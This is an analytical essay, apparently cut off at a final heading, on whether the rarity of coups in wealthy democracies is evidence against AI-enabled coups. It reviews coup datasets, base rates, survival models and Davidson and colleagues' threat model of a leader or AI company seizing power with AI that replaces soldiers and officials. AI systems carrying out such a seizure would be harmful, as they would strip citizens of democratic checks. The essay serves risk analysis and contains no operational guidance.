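# Whether the rarity of coups in wealthy democracies is evidence against AI-enabled coups

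## The question, and what counts as a coup

Coups have almost never happened in rich, long-established democracies, and some people take this as a reason to expect that nobody will use artificial intelligence (AI) to carry one out there. Others reply that, until now, anyone seizing power has needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. They argue that the record depends on this need, which AI could remove.

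Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a coup. Political scientists would call it a coup if a general arrested the president. Many would classify it differently if a president shut down the courts, and they have no category for the head of a company who commands an army of robots.

### Coups and executive takeovers

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup as an "illegal and overt" attempt by soldiers or other elites "within the state apparatus" to remove the sitting chief executive. Because the target must be the chief executive, the paper leaves out a 1959 episode in which military pressure forced the cabinet of Argentina's President Frondizi to resign but Frondizi stayed in office. The attempt must also be illegal, so the definition excludes a Thai general's blunt advice to the prime minister to step down in 2008, which broke no law.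 The attempt need not be violent, and most coups are bloodless.

The people behind the attempt must also belong to the state, as officers or as civilian members of the government. The 1953 overthrow of Iran's Prime Minister Mosaddegh counts as a coup because Iranians inside the state carried it out, with the CIA in a supporting role. Tanzania's army drove out Uganda's ruler, Idi Amin, in 1979, but that was a foreign invasion, not a coup.

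The word "overt" affects what conclusions the data can support. Powell and Thyne required a visible move to take power and excluded plots and rumours, partly because the press often misses them and partly because governments invent them to justify repression. They therefore discarded 167 entries from earlier datasets, including an alleged plot in Haiti in October 2000 that ended with the arrest of eight senior police officers. Such data also omit would-be plotters who sound out a few colonels, are refused and give up.

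Powell and Thyne count an attempt as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. On the web page for the updated dataset, they also accept power held by the perpetrators' agents. The Soviet coup of 1991 counts as a failure because its leaders deposed President Gorbachev for only three days. Powell and Thyne called the one-week threshold "somewhat arbitrary", but preferred it to asking whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, because that would require knowing the plotters' motives. They found 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. An attempt counts as a coup under this definition even if it fails, as Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt point out in *When to Expect a Coup D’État?* (2016), so a country with no recorded coups has had no open failed attempts either.

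Gassebner and his co-authors use the term "military coup" only when the perpetrators include the military. Powell and Thyne chose the wider term because civilians in government often start a coup alone, and the army then decides whether it will work. In 1962, Senegal's Prime Minister Mamadou Dia tried to take power and failed because he could not win support throughout the military. A list restricted to coups involving the military would omit his attempt and would be biased towards attempts that succeeded.

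In an executive takeover, a leader already in office seizes power by removing the checks on that office. This is also called a self-coup, *autogolpe* or executive coup. Powell and Thyne excluded these events, 52 in total, because they are not attempts to unseat the executive.

Executive takeovers can also be slow. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Davidson, of the research institute Forethought, gave Venezuela as the best case study. It was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. A leader on this path fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to give the executive more power. Observers may never agree on when the last check disappeared. Davidson thinks mature democracies have held up well against military coups but, in recent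 years, noticeably less well against executive takeovers. He gave Hungary as a recent example of the second danger.

### Why plotters need other people

In a typical military coup, a senior officer sends troops to occupy important buildings, announces over the radio that the old government has fallen, and waits to see whether anyone objects. Davidson explained the logic to AXRP, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight one another or shoot civilians, so each of them wants to be on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to make everyone expect that the coup will succeed. One common tactic is to call the top commanders together and tell them that they have all already agreed. When nobody objects, the claim seems true. A minority of the armed forces can win this way if the rest stand aside.

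Gassebner and colleagues put the plotters' decision as a calculation. The expected value of an attempt is

E(U) = p × B + (1 − p) × C,

where p is the probability of removing the executive, B is the plotters' net gain if they succeed, and C is what they suffer if they fail, a negative number that may stand for exile, torture or execution. Plotters go ahead if the total exceeds what they have under the status quo. Most of the causes that researchers have proposed for coups work through p. That probability depends heavily on whether the plotters can organise in secret, reassure one another that each will take part, and expect the wider public or much of the elite to accept the new regime.

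The need for cooperation means that anyone seizing or holding power depends on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse. This need continues after the first week. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic regime because discontent was so widespread. Leaders attempting an executive takeover face the same pressure, since they need staff to carry out their policies and a justification that supporters can rally behind.

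### AI-enabled coups

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of state power by one person or a small group in which advanced AI does work that once needed many human supporters. The fullest statement of the idea is *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar in April 2025. They had in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, military planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. They considered such systems much more advanced than any that existed at the time. They thought the people most likely to attempt such a coup were heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, the companies or government programmes that build the most capable systems. They also thought such coups could happen in established democracies.

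These candidates do not all fit the older definitions. A general who used autonomous weapons to depose a president would be carrying out a coup in Powell and Thyne's sense, but a president who used them to disperse the legislature would be carrying out an executive takeover. The head of a private AI company fits neither description because he or she is outside the state apparatus. Davidson calls this third possibility a "corporate coup" and told AXRP that it is necessarily more speculative because there are so few historical cases to compare it with. The nearest precedents he could name were rich American companies operating in very poor countries, such as the fruit company that arranged a military coup in the original "banana republic". He knew of no arms manufacturer that had tried to take over a state with its own weapons. One reason he gave was that weapons have needed soldiers to use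 them, and the soldiers belong to the military.

A count of past coups therefore covers only part of what Davidson and his co-authors warn about.

### The two arguments

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit organisation that gives career advice and produces a podcast, raised the sceptic's doubt early on. An AI-enabled military coup sounds a little like science fiction, and he asked whether such events are very rare and how sceptical a listener ought to be. In steps, the argument from rarity runs like this:

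1. Coups in rich, consolidated democracies have been very rare.
2. The countries at issue are rich, consolidated democracies.
3. What made coups rare in those countries will persist.
4. So an AI-enabled coup in one of them is very unlikely.

A democracy is consolidated when its risk of breakdown has fallen to a lasting low level. The third premise often goes unstated, but the conclusion depends on it because the first two premises describe the past and the present, while the conclusion is about the future.

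Davidson's short answer to 80,000 Hours was that military coups have been common where people could get away with them, and that AI could put an extreme degree of control into very few hands. The reply also has steps:

1. The rarity of coups in rich, consolidated democracies depends on the need for cooperation.
2. Labour-replacing AI, meaning AI and robots that can do the work of soldiers, officials and workers well enough to stand in for them, could remove that need.
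3. So the past rate may not hold once such AI is in use.

Plotters in poor countries have needed cooperation too, and they have often obtained it. The reply's opening premise therefore also includes the claim that people in rich democracies who have the power to refuse to cooperate generally do refuse. Davidson and colleagues say that soldiers in mature democracies stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Davidson said on the podcast that a US president who wanted the military's active help with a takeover would be asking for something its members strongly oppose.

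The argument from rarity concludes that the probability of a coup is low. The reply's conclusion, "may not hold", is weaker because it removes one reason for a low probability without giving a reason for a high one. A person could accept every step of the reply and still think a coup unlikely for other reasons. When pressed for a number for the United States, Davidson gave AXRP a figure of 10 per cent, which he called "very made up". He assumed that a coup would require a couple of steps, each less likely than not, then wondered whether the figure should be higher because either a government or a company might attempt one.

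Davidson and the sceptics agree that military coups in mature democracies are very rare. The United States, which Davidson considers the most important case, is a rich and old democracy by any standard. The two sides disagree about the third premise of the argument from rarity. A defender can argue that wealth, courts or long habit prevent coups regardless of who or what does the work of government. A critic will answer that those things have protected democracies through people who would not follow certain orders, and that a machine might follow them.

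### Base rates, reference classes and hazards

Both arguments are about a rate, so they use three terms from statistics. A reference class is the set of past cases chosen to estimate how likely an event is in a new case. The base rate is how often the event happened in that set. The hazard is the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before.

Suppose a family moves into a house with a one-year-old boiler that has never broken down, and wants to know how likely it is to break down in the coming year. A repair firm has followed 1,000 boilers of the same make from new. In the first year 50 broke down, and in the second year 19 of the other 950 did. That is 69 first breakdowns in 1,950 boiler-years, a base rate of about 3.5 per cent a year. But the hazard, which is the rate among boilers that had not yet broken down, was 5 per cent in the first year and 2 per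 cent in the second, perhaps because the badly made boilers failed early. The family's boiler has survived its first year, so 2 per cent is the better starting point.

The firm could have chosen a different reference class, such as every boiler in the country, or only boilers of this make in districts with hard water. A narrow class resembles the family's case more closely, but it contains fewer boilers, so one or two extra breakdowns can change the estimate a lot.

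Now suppose the firm serviced all 1,000 boilers every autumn, and the family does not plan to have theirs serviced. The 2 per cent figure is too low for their boiler if servicing prevented breakdowns, but it still applies if sound manufacture prevented them. The family cannot tell which it was from the breakdown records alone, because every boiler in them was serviced.

The equivalent of a boiler-year in coup research is usually a country-year, which is one country observed for one year. Some researchers use finer units, and Gassebner and colleagues worked with monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. The reference class might be all countries, all democracies, or only democracies above some level of income and age, and the events counted might be coups alone or executive takeovers as well. Age matters here as it did with the boilers, because a democracy that has lasted fifty years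 may face a much smaller hazard than one in its second year, and averaging the two would then misstate the hazard for both.

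## How often coups happen in rich democracies

### Coups worldwide since 1950

Coups are fairly common worldwide. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, an analysis of Powell and Thyne's data, reports 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful, in more than 12,000 country-years. That is about four attempts per hundred country-years. Powell and Thyne last updated their list on 29 August 2026, adding an attempt in Niger, and warned that substantial revisions would follow. The current total is probably just under 500.

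Other lists are longer. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, has 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Powell and Thyne leave out conspiracies, but the Cline Center has 880 events even without them. Part of the gap comes from choices about which events to include. In January 2025 the Cline Center added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded, and in February 2026 it added 47 from a third dataset, Colpus, by Chin, Carter and Wright. Deccan Chronicle's *Madagascar Military Power Grab Highlights Africa's Coup Problem Beyond the Sahel* gives totals of 601 attempts since 1946 and 299 successes, probably also from Colpus. The lists differ by hundreds of coups, but in all of them about half of the open attempts succeeded.

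Coups have become less frequent since the 1970s, when there were around a dozen attempts a year and about half succeeded, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* Powell and Thyne counted almost three dozen in the whole decade to 2010. *Count of coups by Powell and Thyne* documents a version of their list updated to 2015, which has 474 entries, only 17 more than at the end of 2010.

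The number in Africa then rose again. Index on Censorship reported 13 attempts there from 2021 to 2023, eight of them successful. Within eight weeks in late 2025, soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and tried but failed to take it in Benin, according to DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025). The August 2026 attempt in Niger also failed. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) reports that soldiers fought for several hours in the capital against forces loyal to General Tchiani, whose military regime dates from 2023.

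Most of these attempts took place in poor countries. The Institute for Advanced Study counted 29 from 2010 to the time of its article, 22 of them in countries in the bottom tier of the United Nations' human development ranking. Europe had only 2.6 per cent of the world's attempts between 1950 and 2010. Axios' *Coups are making a comeback* reported in 2022 that Myanmar's was the only attempt outside Africa since 2016.

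### The Argentina threshold

The best-known figure for rich democracies comes from *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997). *Modernization* classified 135 countries as democracies or dictatorships in each year from about 1950 to 1990 and sorted the years by income per head. It measured income in 1985 dollars at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries, and left out six states that earned at least half their income from oil.

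Democracies collapsed 39 times in 1,611 country-years, or 2.4 per cent a year. The poorest, with incomes of $1,000 or less, collapsed 12.5 per cent of the time each year. Above $6,000 there was one collapse in 740 country-years, in Argentina, where the army took power in March 1976. Above $7,000 there were none in 619. These figures are the source of the often-quoted finding that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina in 1975.

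Przeworski (2004), in *Capitalism, Development, and Democracy*, put the Argentine figure at $6,055 and extended the data to 199 countries between 1946 and 1999. About seventy democracies had fallen in poorer countries throughout history. Thirty-five democracies had spent a combined total of about 1,000 years above that income, and all had survived. He counted a country as a democracy if its government did not answer to an unelected power, such as an army or a monarch, and could lose office under the same rules that had brought it to power.

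These figures count democracies that ended, by whatever route, so they leave out coups that failed to end one. In February 1981, for example, officers seized the parliament in Madrid but failed to bring down Spain's new democracy. Spain was by then above the Argentine income level, which it had already passed by 1974, under Franco, when Przeworski gives its income as $7,294.

Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, checked whether the finding had held in the new century. Up to September 2022, they found no military coup against a democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975. Thailand has had around twenty coups since 1932, despite decades of rapid growth, but by their figures it was still below that income level at the coups of 2006 and 2014, though only just in 2014. Later successful coups in Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau do not change the finding, because none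 of those countries was a rich democracy.

Turkey was an exception to the rule. Its government stopped meeting the minimum standard for an electoral democracy sometime between 2016 and 2018, when the country was about 70 per cent richer than Argentina had been. This was an executive takeover, because President Erdoğan brought it about from office. He used a failed military coup in July 2016 as the occasion for a crackdown. That was the second open coup attempt above the income line, after Spain's. Brownlee and Miao also mention the Maldives, where opponents forced out President Nasheed in 2012 in a way that fits neither category neatly.

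The 70 per cent figure uses purchasing-power parity. In constant US dollars, the gap between Turkey and Argentina is only 23 per cent. Turkey is above the line on either measure, but a country as close to the line as Thailand could fall on the other side with a different price series.

### What a record of no coups can prove

A count of zero does not mean that the hazard is zero. Suppose that every rich democracy faces the same hazard p each year, and that each year is independent of the others. The probability of seeing no coup in n country-years is then

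(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent, so a record with no coups would be unlikely if the hazard were any higher. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 1,500 country-years and no coups, the bound is 0.2 per cent a year, or about 2 per cent over a decade.

Przeworski's thirty-five democracies had spent about 1,000 country-years above the income threshold by 1999. If they all stayed above it, they added another 910 by the end of 2025, and other democracies have crossed it since. With about 1,900 country-years and no successful coup, the upper bound on the rate of coups is 0.16 per cent a year, or 1.6 per cent a decade. Counting the events in the Maldives as a coup would raise it to 0.25 per cent a year.

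That calculation makes the record look slightly better than it should. Przeworski and Limongi set their income threshold at the richest democracy that had fallen, so there could be no cases above it in the years they had already examined. The years since 2000 are a fairer test because the threshold had already been published. Those 910 country-years alone give an upper bound of 0.33 per cent a year.

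The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. Sweden in 1976 had almost the same officers, laws and political habits as Sweden in 1975, so a second quiet year there adds little to the first. Survey statisticians handle the same difficulty, for instance when they interview several people in one household, by dividing the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. Here the groups are thirty-five countries with about 54 years each. If the correlation is only 0.05, the 1,900 country-years carry as much information as about 520 independent ones, and the bound rises to nearly 0.6 per cent a year, or between 5 and 6 per cent a decade. The 0.05 is purely illustrative. Nobody can measure the correlation between coups in a record that contains none.

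Rich democracies also resemble one another and have lived through the same period. Many were allies of the United States throughout, and the world has had no depression on the scale of the 1930s since the counts began around 1950. Brownlee and Miao, whose data start in 1920, found that the annual risk of breakdown was about two percentage points higher between the world wars, other things being equal. A shock of that kind could endanger many countries at once, and the counts since 1950 provide very little evidence of how rich democracies would cope.

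### Counting executive takeovers and companies

The counts so far have mostly covered coups, but executive takeovers have become the more common way for a democracy to end. In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) sorted past breakdowns by how they happened. In Polity, a dataset that scores political systems back to the early 1800s, coups account for 44 per cent of breakdowns and takeovers by incumbents for 49 per cent. In Freedom House's ratings, which begin in 1972, the shares are 23 and 76 per cent. Counting only coups would therefore miss about half of the breakdowns in Polity and three-quarters of those in Freedom House's ratings.

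Treisman attributes the shift to a sharp fall in coups, since he finds that incumbents have not been destroying democracies unusually often by historical standards. Brownlee and Miao do find a rise in executive takeovers, estimating that the annual risk of one has gone up by 0.6 percentage points since 2000, while the annual risk of a coup against a democracy has fallen by 0.9 points. On either account, the overall risk to the average democracy has not increased.

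The difference is starker among rich countries because they have hardly any coups. The table compares different kinds of event over the same 1,900 country-years. The 3/n rule applies when there are no events. The 3 becomes 6.3 for two events, 9.2 for four and 11.8 for six.

| Events counted in democracies above the Argentine line | Number | Upper bound per year | Upper bound per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
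| Successful coups | 0 | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| Coup attempts (Spain 1981, Turkey 2016) | 2 | 0.33% | 3.3% |
| The same, plus Turkey's executive takeover and the Maldives | 4 | 0.48% | 4.7% |
| The same, plus failed takeovers (South Korea 2024, United States 2021) | 6 | 0.62% | 6.0% |

The event counts are minimums, since fully matching the coup lists to income data might turn up others. The last row is also open to dispute. South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and had to withdraw it within hours. The American entry is the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, which the Cline Center codes as both a "dissident coup" and an "auto-coup". It would not qualify under Powell and Thyne's definition, because the attackers wanted to keep the sitting president in office.

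The definition of democracy matters as much as the definition of a coup. Treisman lists the richest country to suffer a breakdown under each of several measures: Hungary in 2018 (with an income per head of $26,000 at 2011 prices), Poland in 2016 ($25,000), Malaysia in 2014 ($22,000) and Turkey in 2018 ($19,000). None of the four fell to a coup. Poland is on the list because V-Dem, which collects expert ratings of political systems, stopped classing it as a "liberal" democracy, a much milder change than becoming a dictatorship. Chile, Slovenia, Portugal and the Czech Republic all failed by the same standard in 2019 or 2020. Rich democracies fail quite often by that standard, but most of those failures are nothing like a seizure of power.

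The row that includes executive takeovers is the better starting point for assessing the risk of AI-enabled coups, because Davidson and his co-authors consider heads of state among the people most likely to attempt one. The table has no row for coups by leaders of AI companies, the other group that concerns them. In *Coup leaders*, Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) found that soldiers led most of the world's coups between 1950 and 2020 and civilians led only a small number. None of those civilians was a company head using the company's own products against a rich state.

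The bound of 3/n applies to such a seizure only if n counts country-years in which it could have happened. A country-year in which no company had the means to overpower the state is not evidence about what a company with those means would do. Almost no country-years qualify, so the record sets no limit on the hazard, and it would be a mistake to enter the seizure in the table as another zero out of 1,900.

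### An estimate for the United States

The bounds above are the same for every democracy over the line, although the United States is far richer and older than most of them. To get a figure for one country, a researcher has to use data on democracies that did fall to estimate how the hazard changes with income and age. Treisman did this with survival models, which relate the hazard in each year to how long a democracy has lasted and to its other characteristics. He included income per head, economic growth, previous breakdowns, whether the system was presidential or parliamentary, and how democratic the neighbouring countries were. The models use the Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard to rise or fall steadily over time.

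He ran the models separately on different measures of democracy and then entered the latest US figures. This gave the probability that a country with the income and history of the United States would stop being a democracy in a given year, whether through a coup or by other means.

| Measure of democracy | Country-years in the model | Estimated US hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| Polity (score of 6 or more out of 10) | 3,656 | 0.04% |
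| V-Dem (electoral or liberal democracy) | 3,229 | 0.07% |
| Freedom House ("free") | 1,855 | 0.6% |
| Lexical Index (competitive elections with universal suffrage) | 4,148 | 0.00002% |

On the Polity measure, Germany in 1932 was 115 times as likely to lose its democracy as the United States was in 2018, and Chile in 1972, the year before its coup, was 234 times as likely. No democracy has failed with an estimated risk as low as the American one. The lowest was 0.21 per cent, for Greece in 1949. Treisman calculated that the American economy would have to shrink by about 62 per cent in a year for the country's risk to match Chile's. Even Chile's probability of breakdown was only 11 per cent.

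The models identify which countries are at risk reasonably well. Treisman re-estimated them on data up to 2017 and listed the twenty democracies most at risk in each category. All four of the liberal democracies that V-Dem downgraded in 2019 and 2020 were on his list, as were four of the seven electoral democracies that failed. The models predict the total number of failures less reliably. A simpler version using only income and state capacity, fitted to data up to 1999, predicted 19 breakdowns between 2000 and 2018 by V-Dem's measure, but there were 40. Its predictions were much closer on the other three measures.

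The highest estimate for the United States is 30,000 times the lowest. Treisman asks readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously, and the lowest, based on the Lexical Index, is hard to believe because it amounts to one breakdown in five million years. The Freedom House figure is the highest partly because a country can lose the label "free" while remaining an electoral democracy. Between these extremes, the Polity and V-Dem figures imply a risk of less than 1 per cent a decade. Brownlee and Miao, with a simpler model, give a democracy with an income of $20,000 per head a 97 per cent chance of lasting twenty years, which implies a risk of breakdown of about 0.15 per cent a year.

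All these models are hard to apply to the United States for the same reason. Excluding foreign occupations, no democracy in Treisman's data has failed at an income above about $26,000 or after more than 52 years. The United States had an income of $55,000 in 2018 and, by Polity's dating, had been a democracy for 218 years. The estimate therefore depends on how steeply the risk of failure falls with income and age, which Treisman had to infer from the failures of much poorer and younger democracies.

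## What income, democracy and past coups predict

Researchers have studied the causes of coups statistically since the 1970s, and income and age are only two of the predictors they have tried. Gassebner and colleagues reviewed 42 of these studies and found about a hundred proposed causes but no agreed list. Income per head was the most common, used in 33 studies, while 17 used democracy and 12 used a record of previous coups.

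### Income

In *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, Londregan and Poole (1990) examined 121 countries between 1950 and 1982 and found that governments in poorer countries were significantly more likely to lose power to a coup.

A correlation between poverty and coups does not show that poverty causes coups, because coups may also make countries poorer. Londregan and Poole therefore allowed coups and income growth to affect each other, and used econometric methods that estimate both effects together. The usual way to separate the two effects is to find something that directly affects only one of the outcomes. For example, a collapse in the world price of cocoa makes a cocoa exporter poorer. If the price does not influence the army in any other way, any extra coups that follow must come from the loss of income. After allowing for effects in both directions, Londregan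 and Poole still found a pronounced effect of income on coups, but little sign that coups slowed growth. Later research summarised by Gassebner and colleagues did find that coups slow growth, and attributed the slowdown to successful coups against democracies.

The usual estimate is that each doubling of income per head cuts the probability of a successful coup by 40 to 70 per cent, depending on the region. It appears in The Globalist's *Thailand, Ghana and the Military "Coup Trap"* (2005), an extract from a book by the economist Benjamin Friedman. He credits "one classic study" that described a coup trap, almost certainly Londregan and Poole's, though he does not name them.

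Friedman's own example, Thailand and Ghana, can test this. Thailand's income per head was then $7,500 and Ghana's was $2,200, a gap of nearly 1.8 doublings. Other things being equal, Thailand's risk should have been between 12 and 40 per cent of Ghana's. Nine months after the extract appeared, the Thai army took power, and it did so again in 2014. Ghana has not had a successful coup since 1981. One pair of countries cannot refute an average, but income clearly did not decide which of these two avoided a successful coup.

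Recent growth may matter more than the level of income. Friedman cites a second study, which covers the 1960s to the early 1980s. Income per head fell by an average of 1.4 per cent in years when countries had coups and rose by 2.7 per cent in years without a major change of government. Galetovic and Sanhueza's *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters* (2000), which deals with autocracies, found that a recession raised the probability of a coup attempt in the following year by 47 per cent, while the level of income had only a weak effect.

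In the largest recent study, *Political Fragility* (2024), International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues trained a random forest on data from 192 countries from 1970 to 2019, using 55 variables from one year to predict coup attempts in the next. A random forest is a machine-learning model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts country-years by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is below a certain level, so the model can detect an effect that stops above that level. Risk fell only until income reached about $2,500 per head at purchasing-power parity, and further increases made no difference.

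The United States, with an income of $55,000, is about four and a half doublings above $2,500, ignoring differences in the price base. If each doubling cut the risk by 40 to 70 per cent all the way up, the American risk would be between a tenth and a two-hundredth of the risk at $2,500. But if the IMF result is taken literally, income would not have reduced the risk at all.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Cebotari and colleagues measured the contribution of income in percentage points. Once a country's risk is 1 per cent, halving it removes only half a percentage point, which is small compared with the differences among poor countries. But neither study provides much evidence about how risk changes with income among rich countries, because so few coups happen there.

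### Past coups

Coup attempts tend to recur in the same countries. According to Cebotari and colleagues, about four-fifths of the 97 countries that have had an attempt since 1950 have had more than one. Bolivia has had 23 and Argentina 20. Together with Sudan, Venezuela, Haiti and Burundi, they account for a fifth of the world total.

Coups may cluster in a country such as Bolivia because some lasting weakness keeps producing them, even if no coup causes the next. The coup trap is the stronger claim that a coup itself makes further coups more likely. Londregan and Poole found this extra risk after accounting for the link between coups and low income. They also found that coups had little effect on growth, so the trap in their data cannot work mainly by keeping countries poor. Gassebner and colleagues suggest a more direct route. Plotters need to believe that others will join them, and a recent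 coup shows that people in their position can organise one.

In the IMF model, the probability of another coup dropped substantially only after about 23 years without one. Countries with no coups on record had a lower risk than others, and three or more coups raised it significantly. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a report by four master's students on 150 countries between 1980 and 2024, associates a coup in the past five years with a predicted risk about 10 percentage points higher.

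Argentina, the country on which the income threshold is based, also had one of the worst coup records in the world. Its army had removed several governments in the two decades before the 1976 coup. That coup is at least as good an example of the coup trap as of the risk to democracies at $6,000 per head.

Belkin and Schofer (2003), in *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, objected to judging a country's coup risk from its past coups alone. They distinguished its underlying vulnerability from the triggers of a particular coup, such as a recession, and from the precautions rulers take, known as coup-proofing. Rulers typically divide the armed forces into separate organisations so that officers find it harder to plot together. Belkin and Schofer measured vulnerability by the strength of civil society and the legitimacy of the regime, as well as by past coups.

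They also pointed out that coups may be rare in high-risk countries as well as in low-risk ones. A dictator who fears a coup and maintains four rival security forces might go twenty years without one, and so might the prime minister of Denmark. A list of coups would not distinguish the two countries. Denmark's underlying risk probably is low, but the evidence for that is its far stronger civil society and legitimacy rather than its lack of coups.

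### Democracy and its age

In *Which Democracies Will Last?*, Svolik (2014) asked whether democracies become safer as they age, and whether this differs between coups and executive takeovers. Consolidation can't be observed directly, because a democracy that has survived for ten years may be secure or just lucky. Svolik inferred it from the pattern of breakdowns, using a change-point model to look for an age at which the risk drops sharply and stays down.

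In simplified form, the method uses a record of each democracy's age in every year and whether it broke down. The researcher supposes that the risk of breakdown changes at some age, say twenty, and estimates one rate for younger democracies and another for older ones. The researcher then calculates how probable the actual record would be if those rates were correct, and repeats both steps for every other age and for a risk that never changes. The best-fitting version is the one that makes the record most probable.

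Suppose there were 9 coups in 300 country-years among democracies less than twenty years old, and 5 in 1,000 among older ones. The annual rates would be 3 per cent and 0.5 per cent, compared with about 1.1 per cent for all 1,300 country-years combined. This record is more than 230 times as probable under the two rates as under the single one. Some of that advantage is automatic, because a model with two rates and an adjustable age cutoff always fits at least as well as a model with one rate. Svolik therefore counted a democracy as consolidated only where the fall in risk was large, lasting and statistically significant.

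*The hunt for stable democracy* (2014) covers 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Of these, 55 were military coups, 27 were executive takeovers, and the other eight were civil wars or popular uprisings. The risk of a coup dropped after about two decades of democracy, which cut the annual risk of breakdown from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200. The equivalent ten-year risk fell from about 26 per cent to 5 per cent. The paper found no such drop for executive takeovers.

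Five per cent a decade is well above the risk of less than 1 per cent that Treisman's Polity and V-Dem models imply for the United States. A higher figure is to be expected, since Svolik's covers every democracy that reached its third decade, including many much poorer than the United States.

The result for takeovers is more worrying, because the age of American democracy is evidence against a coup by generals but not, on this evidence, against a takeover by a president. The evidence is fairly thin, though. There were only 27 takeovers in two centuries, so the model could easily have missed a modest decline in risk with age. Svolik did find that economic development lowers the risk of both coups and takeovers. Takeovers were most common in new democracies that had presidential constitutions or were rich in natural resources, while coups were most common in new democracies that had previously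 been military dictatorships.

The drop in coups also has two possible explanations. Each democracy may become safer as it ages, or the fragile ones may fall early and leave the sturdy ones behind. If the second explanation is right, the survivors had some advantage from the start, and their age is only a sign of it.

Cebotari and colleagues found low coup risk in both very liberal and very autocratic countries, and higher risk in other regimes with little political inclusion. Sub-Saharan Africa was an exception: most coups there occurred under the most autocratic governments. Work from LSE also describes mixed regimes, which hold elections but rig them, as especially vulnerable. Voters in these regimes can't remove a bad government as they could in a full democracy, so officers have more excuse to do it for them. Mixed regimes also lack the surveillance and patronage that full autocracies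 use to stop plots.

About 92 per cent of coup attempts since 1950 have been in autocracies. That figure exaggerates the contrast with democracies, because a large share of the world's governments have been autocracies. If autocracies accounted for two-thirds of country-years, for example, their rate of coup attempts would be nearly six times that of democracies. But Gassebner and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Curtis Bell, which found that democracy affects whether coups succeed, not how often people attempt them.

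### Which findings survive a change of model

With a hundred candidate causes, a researcher can usually find some combination that makes a favourite variable look important. Gassebner and colleagues used extreme bounds analysis to address this problem. The method estimates a variable's effect repeatedly, with different sets of other variables, to check whether the result holds.

Each of their regressions predicted whether a coup attempt would occur in a given country and month. Every one included income, growth, democracy, whether the country had had a coup before, and the time since the last one. They then added every combination of up to three variables from a list of 59 others, which made about 34,000 regressions for each of the basic predictors. Testing each of the 59 in the same way took about 1.9 million more regressions.

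The original version of the test is so strict that a few odd results out of thousands can make a variable fail. It fails if the range between the lowest and highest plausible estimates from all the regressions includes zero. Gassebner and colleagues used a milder rule, under which a variable passes if more than 90 per cent of the overall distribution of its estimated effect lies on one side of zero. A variable with no consistent effect would score around 50 per cent.

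The analysis was run in two versions, with just over three million regressions in total. The first allowed for lasting differences between regions. The second used country fixed effects, which remove all lasting differences between countries, so it compares Bolivia only with Bolivia at other times.

| Predictor | Same side of zero, region effects | Regressions where significant | Same side of zero, country effects | Regressions where significant |
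|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | 70% | 22% | 80% | 38% |
| Growth in the previous year | 96% | 79% | 93% | 69% |
| Any previous coup | 99.7% | 99% | 68% | 73% |
| Democracy | 62% | 1% | 53% | 20% |

Growth passed the test in both versions. Income and democracy failed in both, and the average estimate showed democracies as slightly more prone to coups, the opposite of what was expected. A previous coup was the strongest of the four predictors in the first version, which included the time since that coup as a separate variable. It added an average of 1.3 percentage points to the probability of a coup in a given month, roughly three times the average monthly rate worldwide.

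In the second version, a previous coup still had a significant effect in most regressions, but the effect must have been positive in many of them and negative in many others, because the score was only 68 per cent. Gassebner and colleagues blame the lack of variation, since the answer to "has this country ever had a coup?" can change only once. Even so, the evidence for a coup trap is weaker than the first version suggests, because fixed effects are meant to separate the damage done by a coup from the lasting weaknesses of countries that have many.

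Among the other 59 variables, government crises had the most robust link to coups. Purges, repression, insecure property rights and a lack of democratic neighbours also passed the test both times. The size of the armed forces, their budget and coup-proofing did not.

Gassebner and colleagues conclude that democracy and income do not affect a country's vulnerability to coups, but add that failing such a rigorous test is not evidence that a variable has no influence. The second statement is safer. If wealth prevents coups by preventing government crises, for instance, a regression that holds crises constant will leave out part of wealth's effect. Their regressions also assume that doubling income changes the risk by the same number of percentage points everywhere, although a rich country's risk may already be close to zero.

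More importantly, they tested income and democracy separately, while the argument from rarity is about countries that have both. Przeworski and Limongi found that rich *democracies* survive, which could be true even if wealth didn't protect dictators.

### Prediction and cause

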